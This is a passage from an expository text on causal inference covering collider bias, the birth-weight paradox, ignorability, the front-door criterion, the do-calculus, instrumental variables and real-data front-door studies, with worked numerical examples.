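### Common causes, mediators and M-shaped paths

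The most familiar mistake is failing to adjust for a common cause. In the hospital example, ignoring severity made a benefit of ten percentage points look like a harm of fourteen.

Adjusting for a mediator violates the first condition. If the fumigant protects oats only by killing eelworms, an investigator who compares plots with equal eelworm counts after treatment has removed the fumigant's effect from the comparison. Adjusting for other variables affected by the treatment can also cause bias. Greenland and colleagues describe studies of oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining in which researchers worried that bleeding led doctors to look for, and find, more cancers among women taking oestrogen. The researchers therefore compared women with the same bleeding history, and the association between oestrogen and cancer shrank drastically. But bleeding is a collider, because either oestrogen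 or cancer can cause it. Greenland and colleagues think the adjustment more plausibly created a bias than removed one.

It is tempting to conclude that anything measured before treatment is safe to adjust for. The M-shaped diagram is the counterexample. Suppose that in the asthma study, reactivity plays no part, and the school has instead recorded which children had a cough last winter. Pollution and sex both affect coughing, but the cough itself affects neither prescriptions nor asthma:

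antihistamines ← pollution → cough ← sex → asthma

This path forms an M when the two causes are drawn at the top and the cough between them at the bottom. The cough is a collider and blocks the path, so the investigator does not need to adjust for anything, and adjusting for the cough would open the path.

Greenland and colleagues give a numerical example that fits the middle of the M. Of 4,000 children, half are exposed to pollution and half are boys, and exposure is not associated with sex. The chance of a cough is 20 per cent for unexposed girls; pollution adds 40 percentage points, and being a boy adds 20. Among the children with a cough, boys make up 57 per cent of the exposed and 67 per cent of the unexposed.

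Suppose that 75 per cent of exposed children and 25 per cent of unexposed children take antihistamines, that 30 per cent of boys and 10 per cent of girls get asthma, and that antihistamines have no effect. Without adjustment, the asthma rate is 20 per cent in both treated and untreated children, which correctly indicates no effect. Among children with a cough, the rate is 21.7 per cent in the treated and 22.5 per cent in the untreated. Among children without a cough, it is 17.5 per cent in the treated and 18.3 per cent in the untreated. Adjusting for cough therefore makes antihistamines appear to reduce the asthma rate by 0.8 percentage points.

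Pearl uses such cases to warn against the common practice of adjusting for as many pre-treatment measurements as possible. The warning is correct, but the error here is small even though pollution and sex have fairly strong effects. An investigator who can't tell whether a variable is a common cause or the bottom of an M might often do less harm by including it. She can't settle this from the diagram, and Greenland and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not address how much control is needed.

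### Confounders defined by association

Epidemiologists traditionally looked for confounders one variable at a time. Under one conventional rule, a confounder must cause the outcome and be associated with the exposure, but must not be an effect of either. Investigators use another rule, which relies more on associations, to decide whether adjusting for a set of variables S is enough. Under this rule, they can ignore any other variable that is unassociated with the exposure within groups defined by S, or unassociated with the outcome within groups defined by S and the exposure.

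In the M-shaped diagram, the second rule wrongly classifies the cough as a confounder. Pollution makes the cough associated with antihistamines, and sex makes it associated with asthma among children who had the same treatment, but the comparison was already correct without adjusting for the cough.

Greenland and colleagues corrected the rule by testing the leftover variables in two batches. The first batch must be unassociated with the exposure within groups defined by S. The second must be unassociated with the outcome within groups defined by S, the exposure and the first batch. Sex can go in the first batch, and pollution and cough in the second. Sex is unassociated with antihistamines, and among children of the same sex and treatment, pollution and cough are unassociated with asthma, so the investigator does not need to adjust for any of the three. But the corrected rule works only if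 adjusting for S and all the leftover variables together would be enough to remove confounding, and if the exposure affects none of them. The investigator needs causal knowledge to establish either condition.

Pearl argues that every purely statistical definition of confounding must fail, since otherwise investigators could identify confounders from data alone and reach causal conclusions without causal assumptions. In the survey on exercise, mood and sleep, the investigator should adjust for mood if it influences both exercise and sleep. But if exercise improves mood and mood improves sleep, adjusting for mood would hide the whole effect. Both diagrams can fit the same survey answers, so no rule based only on those answers can give the right advice in both cases. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and colleagues (2002) used data on folic acid and birth defects in *Causal Knowledge as a Prerequisite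 for Confounding Evaluation* to argue that evaluating confounding requires causal knowledge, and noted that the common strategies relied mostly on statistical criteria.

### The birth-weight paradox

In 1964 Jacob Yerushalmy reported that among low-birth-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked were less likely to die than those whose mothers did not. At higher birth weights, the babies of smokers were more likely to die. Taken at face value, the first comparison suggests that smoking protects small babies.

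The usual explanation is that birth weight is a collider. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do other, often unmeasured conditions, such as birth defects, that also kill babies. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a commentary that defends causal diagrams, quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele on why this matters. Smoking is probably the reason a smoker's baby is small, but a non-smoker's baby must be small for some other reason, which may be much more dangerous.

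Suppose smokers and non-smokers have equal numbers of births. In each group, 100 babies are small because of a birth defect, and 20 of them die. Another 1,000 smokers' babies and 400 non-smokers' babies are small but have no defect. Of these, 2 per cent of the smokers' babies die and 1 per cent of the non-smokers'. Smoking has doubled the risk of death for small babies without a defect and made no difference for those with one. Yet among all small babies, the death rate is lower for smokers' babies (40 of 1,100, or 3.6 per cent) than for non-smokers' babies (24 of 500, or 4.8 per cent).

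The same crossing of mortality rates appears when researchers compare twins with single babies, or babies of women with and without high blood pressure. It also appears when they group babies by length of pregnancy instead of weight. Joseph (2019) offers a different explanation in *Towards a unified perinatal theory*, based on 47.6 million births and stillbirths in the United States from 2004 to 2015. Overall, 13.2 per 1,000 single babies of women with high blood pressure were stillborn or died soon after birth, compared with 8.2 per 1,000 for women with neither high blood pressure nor diabetes. Among babies born early, however, the death rate was lower for those whose mothers had high blood pressure.

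Joseph answers this by dividing deaths by the number of pregnancies that had reached a given week, rather than by the number of births in that week. In the low-risk group, there were 8,190 deaths among 71,468 births at 30 weeks, or 115 per 1,000. But about 40.7 million pregnancies in that group had reached 30 weeks, and any of those babies could have died, so the risk in that week was only 0.2 per 1,000. With this denominator, the babies of women with high blood pressure had the higher risk at every stage of pregnancy. Joseph attributes the crossing to differences in how quickly the birth rate rises as pregnancy goes on.

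This can happen because deaths per birth equal deaths per continuing pregnancy divided by births per continuing pregnancy. If high blood pressure doubles the risk of death in a given week but quadruples the number of births, deaths per birth halve.

This seems less of a rival to the collider account than it first appears. Doctors deliver many babies early because the mother has high blood pressure, whereas a baby born early to a healthy mother is more likely to have had something else go wrong. Joseph's second calculation avoids the distortion because it does not group babies by when they were born, which high blood pressure affects. But it measures the risk of death in each week of pregnancy, so it does not show whether the mother's condition makes things worse for a baby already born early.

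Loh and Ananth (2025), in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, tried to answer that kind of question by measuring some of the missing causes. They used records of 203,990 single births at 19 American hospitals between 2002 and 2008. In 12,002 of these, the mother had preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure. Doctors started delivery early in 22.6 per cent of the pregnancies with preeclampsia and 2.7 per cent of the others. The outcome was stillbirth from 23 weeks onwards or death in the first month.

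After adjusting for characteristics such as the mother's age, weight and smoking, Loh and Ananth split the effect of preeclampsia on the baby's risk of death into two parts. The indirect part acts through preterm birth. The direct part compares the risk with and without preeclampsia, supposing preterm births were as common in both cases as they are with preeclampsia. They then added three more variables that preeclampsia might affect: early detachment of the placenta, poor fetal growth and infection of the membranes. The results are risk ratios, so a figure below 1 means preeclampsia lowers the risk.

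| Treatment of the three extra variables | Direct effect | Effect through preterm birth | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.60 | 2.59 | 1.56 |
| Included as confounders | 0.64 | 2.41 | 1.54 |
| Included as further mediators | 0.53 | 2.42 | 1.49 |

The total effect of preeclampsia is to raise the risk of death by about half, yet all three analyses estimate that its direct effect is protective, and random variation is unlikely to explain any of these estimates. Treating the three variables as confounders moved the estimate slightly towards 1, while treating them as mediators moved it further from 1. Loh and Ananth conclude that the adjustment did not resolve the paradox and that an unmeasured cause would have to influence death strongly to resolve it.

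Their formula for the simplest analysis gives a rough idea of how strong a hidden condition's effect would have to be. If, among births at a similar stage, 5 per cent of those with preeclampsia and 20 per cent of the others had the condition, it would have to multiply the risk of death by nearly seven to make a true ratio of 1 appear as 0.60. A severe birth defect might do that, but the study doesn't show that one did. Other proposed explanations are that stress matures the baby's lungs early, which is disputed, and that studies miss pregnancies that ended before 20 weeks.

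Colliders are so common in studies that researchers need to check how much bias they could cause. *Investigating the Relationship Between Maternal Smoking During Pregnancy and Offspring Handedness*, from 2025, found that smokers' children were unexpectedly more likely to be right-handed after adjustment for birth weight and other variables, and suggested collider bias as a possible reason. *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox*, also from 2025, used simulation to test this kind of explanation. Among men with localised prostate cancer, heavier men are more likely to die of it. Studying only men who have the cancer could in principle produce that association, but the simulated bias was too small to matter much.

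### Ignorability and Sobel's objection

Rosenbaum and Rubin had stated a condition for successful adjustment in 1983 without using diagrams. Treatment is strongly ignorable given S if, among units with the same S, the potential outcomes are independent of the treatment received and each treatment has some chance of being chosen. In the hospital, treatment is not ignorable overall, because the treated patients would have done worse than the untreated ones if nobody had been treated. It is ignorable given severity; among severe patients, for example, 40 per cent of both the treated and the untreated would have recovered without treatment.

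The adjustment formula follows quickly:

P(Y(x) = y) = Σ_s P(Y(x) = y | s) P(s) = Σ_s P(Y(x) = y | x, s) P(s) = Σ_s P(y | x, s) P(s).

The second equality uses ignorability and the third uses consistency.

Pearl claimed in 1995 that the back-door criterion is equivalent to ignorability and easier to check. The second claim is persuasive. To judge ignorability directly in the asthma study, an investigator would have to ask whether, among children with equally reactive airways, the asthma a child would have had with antihistamines is independent of whether the child took them. Pearl later called such judgments "a formidable mental task". With a diagram, the investigator can consider pollution, sex and reactivity separately, then apply the path test.

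The sociologist Michael Sobel objected to the claim of equivalence. Ignorability implies that P(Y(x) = y | s) equals P(y | x, s). The back-door criterion implies that P(y | do(x), s) equals P(y | x, s). The first statement is about potential outcomes and the second is about a model with an equation deleted, so neither condition implies the other unless

P(Y(x) = y | s) = P(y | do(x), s).

Sobel said that the whole paper rested on assumptions like this one, and that the two quantities need not be identical.

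Pearl agreed that the equivalence depends on the equality, but argued that the equality had good grounds. Under the structural definition of Y(x), the two sides are the same quantity. Robins had also derived the same formula for the effect of an intervention from assumptions about potential outcomes, without deleting any equations.

This answers Sobel for anyone who accepts Pearl's definition of Y(x). But if Y(x) means what would actually happen to a patient if the hospital adopted the treatment, the equality is an empirical claim, and Sobel's objection again raises Freedman's question about evidence.

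Even if the equality holds, calling the back-door criterion and ignorability "equivalent" is too strong. A set that satisfies the criterion makes treatment ignorable, but a set can make treatment ignorable without satisfying the criterion. Suppose a hospital randomises treatment and a clerk keeps an error-prone log of who received it. Treatment affects the log, so the log fails the criterion's first condition, yet treatment is still ignorable given the log, and adjusting for it does no harm in a large sample. Greenland and colleagues mention another exception, in which the associations along several open paths happen to cancel.

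Guido Imbens and Rubin raised a more practical difficulty. In some trials, the treatment given to later patients depends on how earlier patients fared. This kind of assignment can be ignorable, but a diagram of it apparently needs separate variables for every patient. The whole trial would then be a single observation from the diagram, whereas Pearl defines identifiability on the assumption that the investigator can draw unlimited observations.

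## Effects when a common cause is unmeasured

Adjusting for a common cause requires data on it, or on other variables that block the paths through it. In the 1995 paper, Pearl considered a supposed gene that causes lung cancer and also makes its carriers crave nicotine. Nobody has recorded who carries the gene, so an investigator can't adjust for it. She may still work out the effect of smoking on cancer if she can measure a mediator, here the tar in people's lungs.

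### The front-door criterion

Pearl's diagram has four arrows:

smoking → tar → lung cancer

smoking ← gene → lung cancer

There is no arrow from smoking to cancer, so smoking can cause cancer only by depositing tar. There is also no arrow from the gene to tar. Suppose half of all people smoke, and a survey finds these proportions:

| | Have tar | Cancer risk with tar | Cancer risk without tar |
|---|---|---|---|
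| Smokers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Non-smokers | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Overall, 48 per cent of smokers get cancer (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3), compared with 12 per cent of non-smokers (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1). Some of this 36-point difference may come from the gene.

The investigator starts with the effect of smoking on tar. The only back-door path between them is smoking ← gene → cancer ← tar, which is blocked because cancer is a collider. She can therefore treat the association as causal and conclude that smoking raises the proportion of people with tar from 10 to 90 per cent.

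Next she needs the effect of tar on cancer. The back-door path tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer is open, but she can block it by adjusting for smoking. Since half of people smoke, the risk of cancer would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 if everyone had tar, and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20 if nobody did.

If everyone smoked, 90 per cent of people would have tar, so the risk would be 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.38. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.22. Smoking therefore adds 16 percentage points to the risk of cancer, less than half of the observed difference. In symbols, with X for smoking, Z for tar and Y for cancer:

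P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

Here x is the smoking habit that the intervention imposes, and x′ ranges over the habits people actually have. The formula uses both because a person's actual habit, unlike an imposed one, is evidence about the gene.

We can check the answer by inventing a gene that fits the survey. Suppose half of people carry it, and 75 per cent of carriers smoke, compared with 25 per cent of everyone else. Suppose also that tar adds 0.2 to a person's risk of cancer and the gene adds 0.4. These numbers reproduce the whole table. For example, three quarters of smokers are carriers, so smokers with tar have a risk of 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. If everyone smoked, 90 per cent would have tar and half would still be carriers, so the risk would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.38, which matches the formula's result.

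In general, a set of variables Z satisfies the front-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if all of these are true:

- every path that follows the arrows from X to Y passes through Z;
- there is no open back-door path from X to Z;
- X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

The data must also include some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it, as Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) explain in *The Paper of How*. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, nobody could separate the effect of tar from the effect of the gene.

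Statisticians had long warned against adjusting for anything the treatment affects, and the warning applies here to ordinary adjustment for tar. Among people with the same amount of tar, smokers have a risk 20 points higher than non-smokers, and the gene accounts for the entire difference. The front-door formula avoids this mistake by using tar in two separate steps.

The same pattern appears in Pearl's formula for the oat farm. If Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are the eelworm counts before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season, the effect of fumigation X on the yield Y is

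P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z₂, z₃) P(z₂ | x, z₁) Σ_x′ P(z₃ | x′, z₁, z₂) P(x′, z₁),

where the first sum is over z₁, z₂ and z₃. Last year's eelworms have the role of the gene, the count after treatment that of tar, and the count at the end of the season that of cancer.

### The do-calculus

Deriving such formulas by writing out the unmeasured variables and eliminating them is laborious. Pearl offered three rules instead, now known as the do-calculus. Each rule replaces an expression containing do() with an equal one, provided the diagram passes a d-separation test. The aim is to reach an expression without do(). In these rules, X, Y, Z and W can each be a set of variables, and X and W can be empty.

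**Rule 1** lets the investigator ignore an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Z from Y in the diagram without the arrows into X.

**Rule 2** lets her treat an intervention as an observation, or the reverse:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W d-separate Z from Y in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.

**Rule 3** lets her ignore an intervention:

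P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Z from Y in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. Any variable in Z that is upstream of a variable in W keeps its incoming arrows.

Rule 1 is the ordinary d-separation test, applied to the diagram after an intervention on X. In Rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths from Z to Y. If X and W block all of these, any remaining association between Z and Y is the effect of Z, so observing z and setting z lead to the same prediction for Y. In Rule 3, deleting the arrows into Z leaves only the paths along which setting Z could affect Y.

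Rule 3 has an exception because an intervention can change what an observation is evidence of. Suppose smoking were harmless, but the gene still caused both smoking and cancer. Stained fingers would then be evidence of smoking, and so of the gene and a higher risk of cancer. If an experimenter decided who smoked, stained fingers would no longer be evidence of the gene. Therefore P(cancer | do(smoking), stained fingers) differs from P(cancer | stained fingers), even though smoking has no effect on cancer.

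To derive the front-door formula, we first split the effect according to the amount of tar, which needs only ordinary probability:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

Then we remove each do():

1. P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x), by Rule 2. Without the arrow out of smoking, the only path from smoking to tar goes through cancer, which is a collider.
2. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), by Rule 2 in reverse. Without the arrows into smoking and out of tar, no path joins tar to cancer.
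3. P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)), by Rule 3. Without the arrows into smoking and into tar, no path joins smoking to cancer.
4. P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | do(z), x′) P(x′ | do(z)), by ordinary probability.
5. P(x′ | do(z)) = P(x′), by Rule 3. Changing the tar in people's lungs does not change whether they smoke.
6. P(y | do(z), x′) = P(y | z, x′), by Rule 2. Smoking blocks the only back-door path from tar to cancer.

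Substituting these results into the first equation gives the front-door formula. Adding a do() in step 2 makes it possible to remove do(x) in step 3.

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. Two groups proved in 2006 that they are: Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl. This result, called completeness, means that some sequence of the rules will turn any identifiable effect into an expression about observed quantities. If no sequence does this for an effect, no other method can compute it from the same diagram and data. Huang and Valtorta's proof also provides a procedure for finding the sequence, using only Rules 2 and 3. In another 2006 paper, *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, Shpitser and Pearl extended the result to effects within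 a subgroup, such as people with a particular symptom.

### Where the derivation stops

If nobody had measured tar, the diagram would have an arrow from smoking to cancer and an unmeasured gene that influences both. Rule 2 could not replace do(x) with x, because the path through the gene would be open and no measured variable could block it. Rule 3 could not remove do(x), because smoking may affect cancer. Since the rules are complete, there would be no formula for calculating the effect from the observed data.

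As with the hospital that had not recorded severity, two models can agree on all the observed data but differ on whether smoking causes cancer. In the first, the gene has no effect on cancer, and smoking raises the risk from 12 to 48 per cent. In the second, smoking is harmless. Half of people carry the gene, and 80 per cent of carriers smoke, compared with 20 per cent of non-carriers. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.6 and non-carriers never do, so the risk is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent in smokers and 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent in non-smokers.

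In both models, half of people smoke and 30 per cent have cancer. If everyone gave up smoking, the proportion with cancer would fall to 12 per cent in the model where smoking is harmful and stay at 30 per cent in the other.

Measuring tar helps because, if smoking and tar were both harmless, smokers with tar would have the same cancer risk as smokers without it. In the survey, the risk was 0.5 with tar and 0.3 without. This difference counts against the harmless-smoking model only if nothing unmeasured influences both tar and cancer, as in the diagram.

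Pearl also showed that the effect of X on Y is never identifiable if X shares an unmeasured common cause with a variable it directly influences on a causal path to Y. If the gene also affected how much tar the lungs retain, the front-door formula would be wrong, and no other formula using the same three variables could replace it.

### Instruments and bounds

Another way to deal with an unmeasured common cause is to find an instrumental variable, which influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no unmeasured causes with the outcome. In a randomised trial where some patients don't take the drug they are offered, the offer is an instrument.

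Suppose a trial offers a drug to 1,000 patients chosen at random. Of the 800 who take it, 520 recover, and of the 200 who refuse it, 60 recover. Another 1,000 patients have no access to the drug, and 500 of them recover.

Comparing patients by whether they took the drug is misleading, because those who refused it may have been sicker to begin with. Of those who took it, 65 per cent recovered, compared with 47 per cent of all those who did not (560 of 1,200). Comparing patients by whether they were offered the drug is fair, because the offer was random. The offer raised recovery from 50 to 58 per cent, but this is the effect of offering the drug, not of taking it.

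The trial does set limits on the effect of taking the drug. If every patient took it, the 520 recoveries per 1,000 would still occur, and anywhere from none to all of the 200 refusers would recover. The recovery rate would therefore be between 52 and 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if nobody took the drug. The drug adds between 2 and 22 percentage points, so it helps on average. Pearl noted that the upper and lower bounds coincide for some data, but identifiability requires an exact answer for every distribution that fits the diagram.

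Investigators can get an exact figure by assuming more. If the drug has the same effect on everyone, that effect is the difference in recovery between the two groups divided by the difference in the share who took the drug, which gives 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 percentage points. The same division works in any linear model. Even if the effect varies, 10 points is the average effect among patients who take the drug when offered it, since the offer did not affect those who refused. Economists call this a local average treatment effect.

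If patients who were not offered the drug could buy it elsewhere, the last interpretation would also require monotonicity, meaning that the offer never stops anyone from taking the drug. Suppose half of patients take the drug only if offered it, and it raises their chance of recovery by 10 points. Another 20 per cent take it only if not offered it, and it raises their chance by 25 points. The difference in recovery rates between patients who were offered the drug and those who were not is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 0, although the drug helps everyone who takes it.

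In their comment on the 1995 paper, Imbens and Rubin pointed out that monotonicity is hard to represent in a diagram. The arrow from the offer to the treatment is the same whether or not some patients are contrary. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, called this an important example of a result that diagrams cannot derive.

That is correct, and it shows a limit of the completeness result. The do-calculus can derive everything that follows from the arrows, but monotonicity and Imbens and Rubin's example of a treatment that affects only sick people both concern the functions behind the arrows. A similar assumption about outcomes is important in "Necessity and sufficiency of a cause".

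### Surrogate experiments

An investigator who can't randomise a cause may be able to randomise something that influences it. In Pearl's example, an experiment on diet is enough to find the effect of cholesterol on heart disease if both of these are true:

- diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol;
- the effect of cholesterol on heart disease is identifiable in the diagram without the arrows into diet.

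If diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, then setting both diet and cholesterol has the same effect on heart disease as setting cholesterol alone. By Rule 3, P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), where X is cholesterol, Y is heart disease and Z is diet. The investigator can therefore look for the effect of cholesterol within the diet experiment, where fewer variables influence diet.

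Suppose an unmeasured gene influences both diet and cholesterol, and unmeasured stress influences both diet and heart disease. Ordinary health records would not reveal the effect of cholesterol. If the investigator does not adjust for diet, this path is open:

cholesterol ← diet ← stress → heart disease

If she does adjust for diet, she blocks that path but opens another, on which diet is a collider:

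cholesterol ← gene → diet ← stress → heart disease

Randomising diet removes the arrows from the gene and from stress into diet, which breaks both paths. Among people assigned the same diet, the association between cholesterol and heart disease, P(y | x, do(z)), is then the effect she wants. This association should be the same for every diet, which gives her a partial check on her assumptions.

These conditions are hard to meet. A diet that lowers cholesterol may also contain less salt, which affects the heart through blood pressure rather than cholesterol. The conditions also fail if something unmeasured influences both cholesterol and heart disease, unless the investigator can measure a mediator between the two and use the front-door formula. Without such a mediator, diet serves only as an instrumental variable, and the trial yields either bounds on the effect or an answer that depends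 on extra assumptions.

### Doubts about the front door

Cox and Wermuth accepted the mathematics of the front-door criterion but doubted that researchers could often use it. The criterion requires that the unmeasured cause have no direct effect on the mediator, and they thought situations where an investigator could assume this with any confidence were "likely to be exceptional".

In his smoking example, Pearl wrote that the formula would give the effect of smoking provided that smoking causes cancer only through tar. Imbens and Rubin objected that the formula also depends on other assumptions hidden in the diagram. For example, smokers may be more likely to live in cities, where they breathe in tar from polluted air, or to spend time with other smokers and inhale their smoke.

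Pearl apologised for having mentioned only one condition, but denied that the others were hidden. A diagram that allowed for city air would show an unmeasured common cause of smoking and tar, and readers could see that his showed none. He argued that an investigator who looks at any pair of variables in a diagram will be led to ask whether she has left something out.

Pearl is right that the diagram states the assumption, but Imbens and Rubin had found a good reason to think it false. City air would bias both parts of the front-door estimate. The formula would attribute to smoking some of the tar that came from traffic. It would also misestimate the effect of tar on cancer, because smoking would be a collider between city life and the gene, and adjusting for it would open a path from tar to cancer through city life and the gene.

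The example has not become more convincing since. Imbens (2019) recounts three objections by Freedman: the gene might affect tar deposits, smoking might cause cancer by other routes, and nobody can accurately measure tar in living people. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Dana Mackenzie did not dispute Freedman's criticisms and deferred to cancer specialists. Imbens reasonably concludes that if nobody will defend the assumptions in the standard example, probably few credible examples exist. He also notes that randomisation can ensure that an instrument shares no causes with the outcome, but no such design can rule out shared causes for the mediator in a front-door study.

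*On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (Bhattacharya and Nabi, 2022) showed, however, that investigators can sometimes test the assumptions with an additional variable. Suppose cigarette prices differ between regions and affect cancer only by changing how many people smoke. If Pearl's diagram is correct, the formula for the effect of tar on cancer should give the same answer in regions where cigarettes are cheap and regions where they are expensive. If smoking also caused cancer directly, the calculated risk for a given amount of tar would be higher where more people smoke.

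### The clofibrate trial

Rosenbaum's objection came from the Coronary Drug Project, a randomised trial that compared several drugs for lowering blood fats, including clofibrate, with a placebo. Patients who took their pills reliably were less likely to die within five years:

| | Took pills reliably | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15% died | 25% died |
| Placebo | 15% died | 28% died |

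A drug can only work if the patient consumes it, so Rosenbaum drew this diagram:

assigned treatment → amount of clofibrate consumed → survival

Clofibrate did not prolong life, since total mortality was similar in the clofibrate and placebo groups. Yet if the diagram is correct, the difference between 15 and 25 per cent is an effect of clofibrate, and the front-door theorem implies that the drug prolongs life. The corresponding difference in the placebo group was even larger.

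Pearl replied that Rosenbaum had used the wrong diagram. Patients who take their pills reliably may differ from others in ways that affect survival, so there is an unmeasured common cause of consumption and survival. This makes assignment an instrument, and the effect of consuming the drug is not identifiable.

He added that the trial's data contradict Rosenbaum's diagram, which implies that assignment has no association with survival among patients who consumed the same amount of clofibrate. Patients in the placebo group consumed none. If the unreliable patients in the clofibrate group consumed almost none, the diagram implies that about 25 per cent of the placebo group should have died, as the unreliable patients did. But the clofibrate group's overall mortality must have been below 25 per cent, because it is an average of 15 per cent for reliable patients and 25 per cent for unreliable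 ones, and the placebo group's mortality was similar.

The example violates the theorem's conditions, so it does not refute the theorem. But it shows how easy it is to draw a plausible diagram that is wrong. The trial also had the advantage of a placebo group, which most observational studies lack. That group showed how much reliable patients differ from unreliable ones when neither received the drug.

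### Front-door estimates from real data

The most informative test of the front-door formula so far has the same structure as the clofibrate example. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial evaluated job training under the United States Job Training Partnership Act. About 20,000 people applied, and the control group could not receive the programme's services for 18 months. Many people offered training never took it. In the sample analysed in *More Powerful Multiple Testing in Randomized Experiments with Non-Compliance* (2016), 3,316 of the 5,009 people assigned to training (66.2 per cent) received it.

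Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, asked whether they could find the effect of signing up on later earnings without using the control group. They used actually receiving training as the mediator. Nobody could receive it without signing up, so the front-door formula for those who signed up reduces to

effect = proportion who trained × (earnings of those who trained − earnings of those who did not).

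The people who dropped out therefore stand in for a control group. As in the clofibrate trial, this is risky because those who turn up for training might have earned more anyway. Glynn and Kashin expected the formula to overstate the effect for adult men.

They corrected this comparison by repeating it with earnings from before the programme, when training could not have had any effect, and subtracting the result. Suppose those who trained earned $900 more than the dropouts before the programme and $1,500 more afterwards. The corrected difference is $600, and if two thirds of those who signed up took the training, signing up raised average earnings by $400. This assumes that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without training.

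Glynn and Kashin report that these techniques can recover the result of the randomised trial. Bellemare and colleagues describe the match as close but not exact. The match is encouraging for the corrected method, but less so for the front-door criterion, because Glynn and Kashin say that the criterion's assumptions do not hold for job training. The earlier earnings served the same purpose as the placebo group in the clofibrate trial.

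Bellemare and colleagues looked for a case where the assumptions do hold, and chose shared rides with Uber and Lyft. Passengers tip less when they have agreed to share a ride for a lower fare, but these passengers may simply be thriftier. Agreeing to share does not guarantee a shared ride, because the app also has to find another passenger going the same way. The mediator was whether the passenger actually shared the ride. The researchers compared trips with the same full fare, origin and destination, taken in the same two-hour period on the same day, so that whether the app found a match was close to chance.

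The researchers concluded that most of the difference in tipping comes from who chooses to share and not from sharing itself. The assumptions are more credible here than in the smoking example, because the mediator is determined by an algorithm that has no information about how generous a passenger is. A direct effect of agreeing to share is harder to rule out. For example, passengers might tip differently because they paid a lower fare. The researchers tried to avoid this by measuring tips as a percentage of the full fare.

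*Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2025) applies an extended front-door formula to a trial that assigned 640 infants to eat or avoid peanuts. Some families did not follow their instructions, for reasons that were generally unknown, so the paper estimates the effect of the peanuts the children actually ate. The mediators were three kinds of peanut antibody in the children's blood, measured at 12, 30 and 60 months. Eating peanuts throughout, rather than eating few or none, was estimated to lower the proportion of children with a peanut allergy at age five by 7.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 10.2).

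Breum and colleagues think peanuts probably affect allergy entirely through the immune system, but acknowledge that the three antibodies may not capture the whole immune response. Peanuts eaten by other people in the household might also affect both a child's antibodies and the child's risk of allergy.

Two of their other estimates give a further reason for caution. They estimated that the proportion of children who developed an allergy would have been 7.0 points lower than it actually was if every child had eaten peanuts, but only 0.8 points higher if none had. The trial intended about half the children, chosen at random, to eat peanuts and the rest to avoid them. If they had done so, the two groups would have been alike, and each figure should be about 3.9 points, half the total difference of 7.8. The imbalance suggests either that many families did not follow their instructions or that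 the antibodies do not account for all of the effect.

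## What justifies the arrows

Every formula for a causal effect in the earlier sections holds only if the diagram is correct. An investigator can check part of a diagram against the data she already has, because some missing arrows imply independencies. Support for the rest has to come from experiments, earlier research or knowledge of the subject. In his 1995 paper, Pearl left the work of finding that support to the investigator, and several statisticians who commented on the paper thought this was the hard part.

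### What the data can contradict

*Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026), a formal account of when measurements refute a diagram, imagines a researcher who believes that extra caffeine has no direct effect on students' grades once course load is taken into account. The simplest diagram of this kind is

caffeine ← course load → grades

The only path between caffeine and grades is a fork at course load, so they should have no association among students with the same course load. Suppose that among many students taking five courses, 60 per cent of those who avoid coffee pass everything, compared with 45 per cent of those who drink a lot of it. The diagram is then wrong, but these figures do not show where. Caffeine may harm grades, worry about bad grades may lead students to drink more coffee, or insomnia may cause both coffee drinking and bad grades.

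The researcher could make this prediction only because she left out the third arrow, from caffeine to grades.

The hospital's diagram of severity, treatment and recovery has this form. Suppose the investigator adds frailty, which nobody recorded, and draws an arrow from it to recovery but none to treatment. Because that second arrow is missing, she can adjust for severity alone and conclude that treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points.

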